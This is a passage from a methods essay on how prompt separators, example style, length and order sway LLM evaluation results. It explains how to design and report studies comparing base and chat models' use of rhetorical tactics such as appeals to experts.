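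*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separates the example questions in a prompt. It tried 30 characters, including commas and hash signs, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The gap in score between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned. Su and colleagues could put any of the models first in the ranking by choosing the character.

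The gap between the best and worst scores can exaggerate how much a typical choice of format matters. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", a gap of over 45 points. But its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The gap between best and worst also tends to grow as researchers try more formats. The standard deviation is therefore more useful for planning a study, although the extremes are also worth reporting.

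There is less evidence about style. Jang, Ahn and Shin (*RCScore*, 2025) gave ten chat models the same mathematics and science problems with the instruction phrased as a statement, a question, an exclamation or a command. They scored how similar the answers were in grammar, vocabulary and organisation, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.3 70B on school mathematics, the similarity was 0.44 when the software chose tokens with some randomness and 0.67 when it always chose the most probable token. In the second case, repeating the same instruction would normally give the same answer, so most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the phrasing. The study also found accuracy gaps of up to 16.7 points, but the largest gap was on a competition with only 30 problems, where it amounts to five problems.

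### Drawing many sets of example answers

A researcher can use a script to draw sets of three example answers at random instead of choosing one set. The answers should come from a pool with a stated origin, such as 60 question-and-answer pairs that several people wrote on subjects outside the test. Similarly, in their 2025 study of persuasive conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each model to one of eight prompts with different rhetorical strategies, such as storytelling or presenting many facts, so that their results would not depend on a single prompt.

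Random sets show how much the result varies, but not which feature of the examples causes the variation. For that, the researcher has to change one feature at a time:

- for style, write each example answer in a plain and a restyled version with the same facts and about the same number of words;
- for length, write a short and a long version in each style. The long version needs extra facts, and these should not introduce new tactics;
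- for order, use the same examples in a different sequence. Three examples have six possible orders;
- for number, compare prompts with one, three and six examples from the pool.

It is hard to change only one thing about a prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested each model with five versions of a prompt, including a paraphrase, one that changed the order of instruction and question, and one that added three examples. On reasoning questions, however, the version labelled as a change of format also told the model to think step by step, so a change in accuracy could be due to the format or the extra reasoning.

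Two styles and two lengths give four formats. If each set of questions appears in all four, differences between the formats can't come from the subjects of the examples. Both models should receive every prompt, because the aim is to measure how the gap between them changes. The results should include the gap for each format as well as the average, since large gaps in opposite directions can partly cancel and leave a modest average.

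### Why more answers from one set don't help

*When Stability Fails* (2026) had language models select genes from the same experimental data using different prompts. Repeated runs of each prompt gave highly stable results, but the results differed markedly between prompts. Running a single prompt many times would have made the results look more certain than they were.

The same problem affects tactic frequencies. Let p be a tactic's average frequency over all the sets a researcher might draw, and let σ be the standard deviation of its true frequency from one set to another. With S sets and n answers from each, the variance of the estimated average is approximately

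σ²/S + p(1 − p)/(S·n)

The first term comes from the choice of example sets and the second from the limited number of answers. If p is 0.30 and σ is 0.08, or 8 percentage points, then 400 answers from one set give a standard error of

√(0.08² + 0.30 × 0.70 / 400) = 0.083

or about 8.3 points. With 25 answers from each of 16 sets, it is

√(0.08² / 16 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 400) = 0.030

or about 3.0 points. Both designs require somebody to code 400 answers, so the second costs little more. The table shows some other possibilities:

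| Example sets | Answers per set | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 8.3 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 16 | 25 | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.3 points |

The σ of 8 points is an assumption. GPT-4o's standard deviation over separators is close to that, but it was measured for accuracy on a multiple-choice test, and nobody seems to have measured σ for a rhetorical tactic in wrong answers. When Lin and colleagues replaced URIAL's three examples, the average quality score barely changed, but two sets of examples are too few to estimate a standard deviation.

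The formula assumes that the sets are independent random draws from the pool, and that each answer is independent of the others once its set is known. Reusing questions violates the second assumption. If all 16 sets use the same 25 questions, adding sets won't average out the peculiarities of those questions. Each set should have its own random questions, the same ones for both models. The standard error also applies only to the pool. If one person wrote all 60 example answers and likes to cite studies, the 16 sets may give similar frequencies that are all too high.

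To estimate σ, the researcher has to subtract the variance due to chance from the variance of the observed frequencies and take the square root. With 25 answers per set and a frequency of 30%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 9.2 points, so the lowest and highest of 16 sets would typically be about 32 points apart even if the examples had no effect. If the observed standard deviation is 12.2 points, σ is √(12.2² − 9.2²), or about 8 points.

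The simplest way to estimate the standard error of the gap between two models is to calculate the gap for each set, then divide the standard deviation of these gaps by √S, where S is the number of sets. With 16 sets and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 3.75 points and the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. Using the same sets for both models can make the comparison more precise than using separate ones, because if a set full of rhetoric raises both models' frequencies equally, the increase cancels out in the gap.

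### Gaps that change sign

Suppose that a preference-trained model appeals to experts 12 points more often than its base model with plain examples, and 9 points less often with restyled ones. If w is the weight on plain examples, the average gap is

12w − 9(1 − w)

This is positive if w is above 3/7, or about 43%, and negative if it is below. A researcher who considers plain examples more natural would conclude that training increased the tactic, while one who prefers restyled examples would conclude that training reduced it. Researchers can't use the data to decide between these conclusions, because a base model has no usual format that would fix the weights.

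If the gaps were 12 and 3 points, any weighted average of them would be positive, so the researchers could disagree about the size of the effect and still agree that it was an increase. A general claim that training increases the use of a tactic therefore requires a positive gap in all reasonable formats. If the sign varies, the results support only narrower claims, such as that the trained model uses the tactic less often when both models see restyled examples.

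A change of sign is evidence that a result depends on the prompt only if chance is unlikely to explain it. If the true frequencies are 35% and 25% in every set, comparing 25 answers from each model will give a negative gap about 18% of the time, or in about three of 16 sets. Researchers should therefore combine the sets in each format and look for sign changes between formats. With 400 answers per model in each format, the standard error of each gap is only about 3 points.

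Researchers should also decide in advance which formats are reasonable, for example by requiring both models to give valid answers at least 90% of the time. Otherwise critics could keep trying formats until the sign of the result changed, and researchers could drop any format that gave an awkward result.

### Adding a tactic to the example answers

A direct way to test whether the model copies a tactic from the example answers is to put the tactic into none, one, two or all three of them, then count how often it appears in new answers. Random sets of examples may show that the examples affect the result without showing that the model copied a tactic from them.

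Everything else in the examples should stay the same. Each answer needs two versions of one sentence, such as "Experts agree that wind turbines produce no smoke" and "While they turn, wind turbines produce no smoke." Both have eight words and make the same point, but only the first appeals to experts. Three answers with two versions each give eight prompts: one without the tactic, three with it in one answer, three with it in two and one with it in all three. Using all eight also shows whether the position of the tactic matters. It might, because in studies summarised in *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), people were more likely to reuse a sentence structure after repeated exposure to it, and this effect faded when other material came in between.

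Base models reuse sentence structures too. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven base models complete sentences such as "The student sent the". When the preceding sentence had the form "gave a toy to a man", the models used that form more often than when it had a different structure or was absent. The effect was stronger when the new sentence mentioned somebody from the previous one, which suggests that examples on subjects close to the test questions may cause more carry-over.

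Pucci and colleagues also tested the alternative form, "gave a man a toy", which the models produced less often. The frequency of this rarer form rose more in relative terms, while the common form's rose more in absolute terms. Results for rare and common tactics should therefore include both relative and absolute changes. A rise from 2% to 6% triples a tactic's frequency but adds fewer percentage points than a rise from 30% to 40%.

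The test can also reveal unequal copying. In the earlier example, both models would use a tactic in 30% of wrong answers by themselves, but the base model copies with strength k = 0.6 and the chat model with strength 0.2. The test would give these results:

| Example answers with the tactic | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 12% | 24% |
| 1 of 3 | 32% | 31% |
| 2 of 3 | 52% | 37% |
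| 3 of 3 | 72% | 44% |

The rise from the first row to the last gives each model's k. Dividing the first-row value by 1 − k gives the model's own rate, which is 30% for both the base model (12% / 0.4) and the chat model (24% / 0.8).

Real data may not follow this simple rule. For example, a model could copy a tactic fully after seeing it once and hardly change after that. The two middle rows can be used to check, because under the rule each added example raises the frequency by the same amount. If the points don't lie roughly on a straight line, the calculated "own rate" has no clear meaning, but a plot of the frequencies still shows how strongly the examples influence each model.

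Adding a harmless stylistic marker to the example answers makes the results easier to interpret. The last sentence could begin with "In short," in some example answers and with a neutral phrase of the same length in the others. The researcher would distribute the marker independently of the tactic and count both in the new answers. If neither becomes more common, the model may not copy much from these examples, or the study may be too small to detect copying. If only the marker becomes more common, the model copies surface style but not this tactic. If adding "In short," also makes appeals to experts more common, an unrelated edit can change the tactic's frequency, so the researcher can't attribute the whole rise in the main test to copying.

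A study of carry-over should also count exact copies of the prompt's wording separately from new uses of a tactic. A model that repeats "Experts agree that" word for word may have learned only a phrase, while one that writes "Scientists have confirmed" has picked up the tactic. Software can find the exact copies. For example, Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, had GPT-5.4 write fictional interviews and automatically rejected any that contained leftover text from the prompt's examples. A study of carry-over should keep such answers so that it can count them.

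The whole test needs repeating with several sets of three examples, for the same reasons that any other prompt needs varying. No published study appears to have run the test on wrong answers, or to have counted tactics in a base model's wrong answers while systematically varying the prompt.

### What to report

A paper that compares tactic frequencies between a base model and an assistant should give readers:

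- the exact checkpoints, the full text of every prompt, and the stopping rule and decoding settings for each model;
- where the example answers came from, how the researchers drew the sets, and how often each tactic appears in the examples themselves;
- the number of questions, valid answers and wrong answers for every combination of model and format, with the lengths of the wrong answers;
- the tactic frequency for each of these combinations, including at least one format that both models received, so that readers can split the gap into its template and shared-prompt parts;
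- the gap for each format, the weights behind any average, and the standard deviation of the gap between example sets;
- the coder's error rates, separately for each model;
- the results of the test with added tactics, including the marker;
- the raw outputs, so that others can recount them with different rules.
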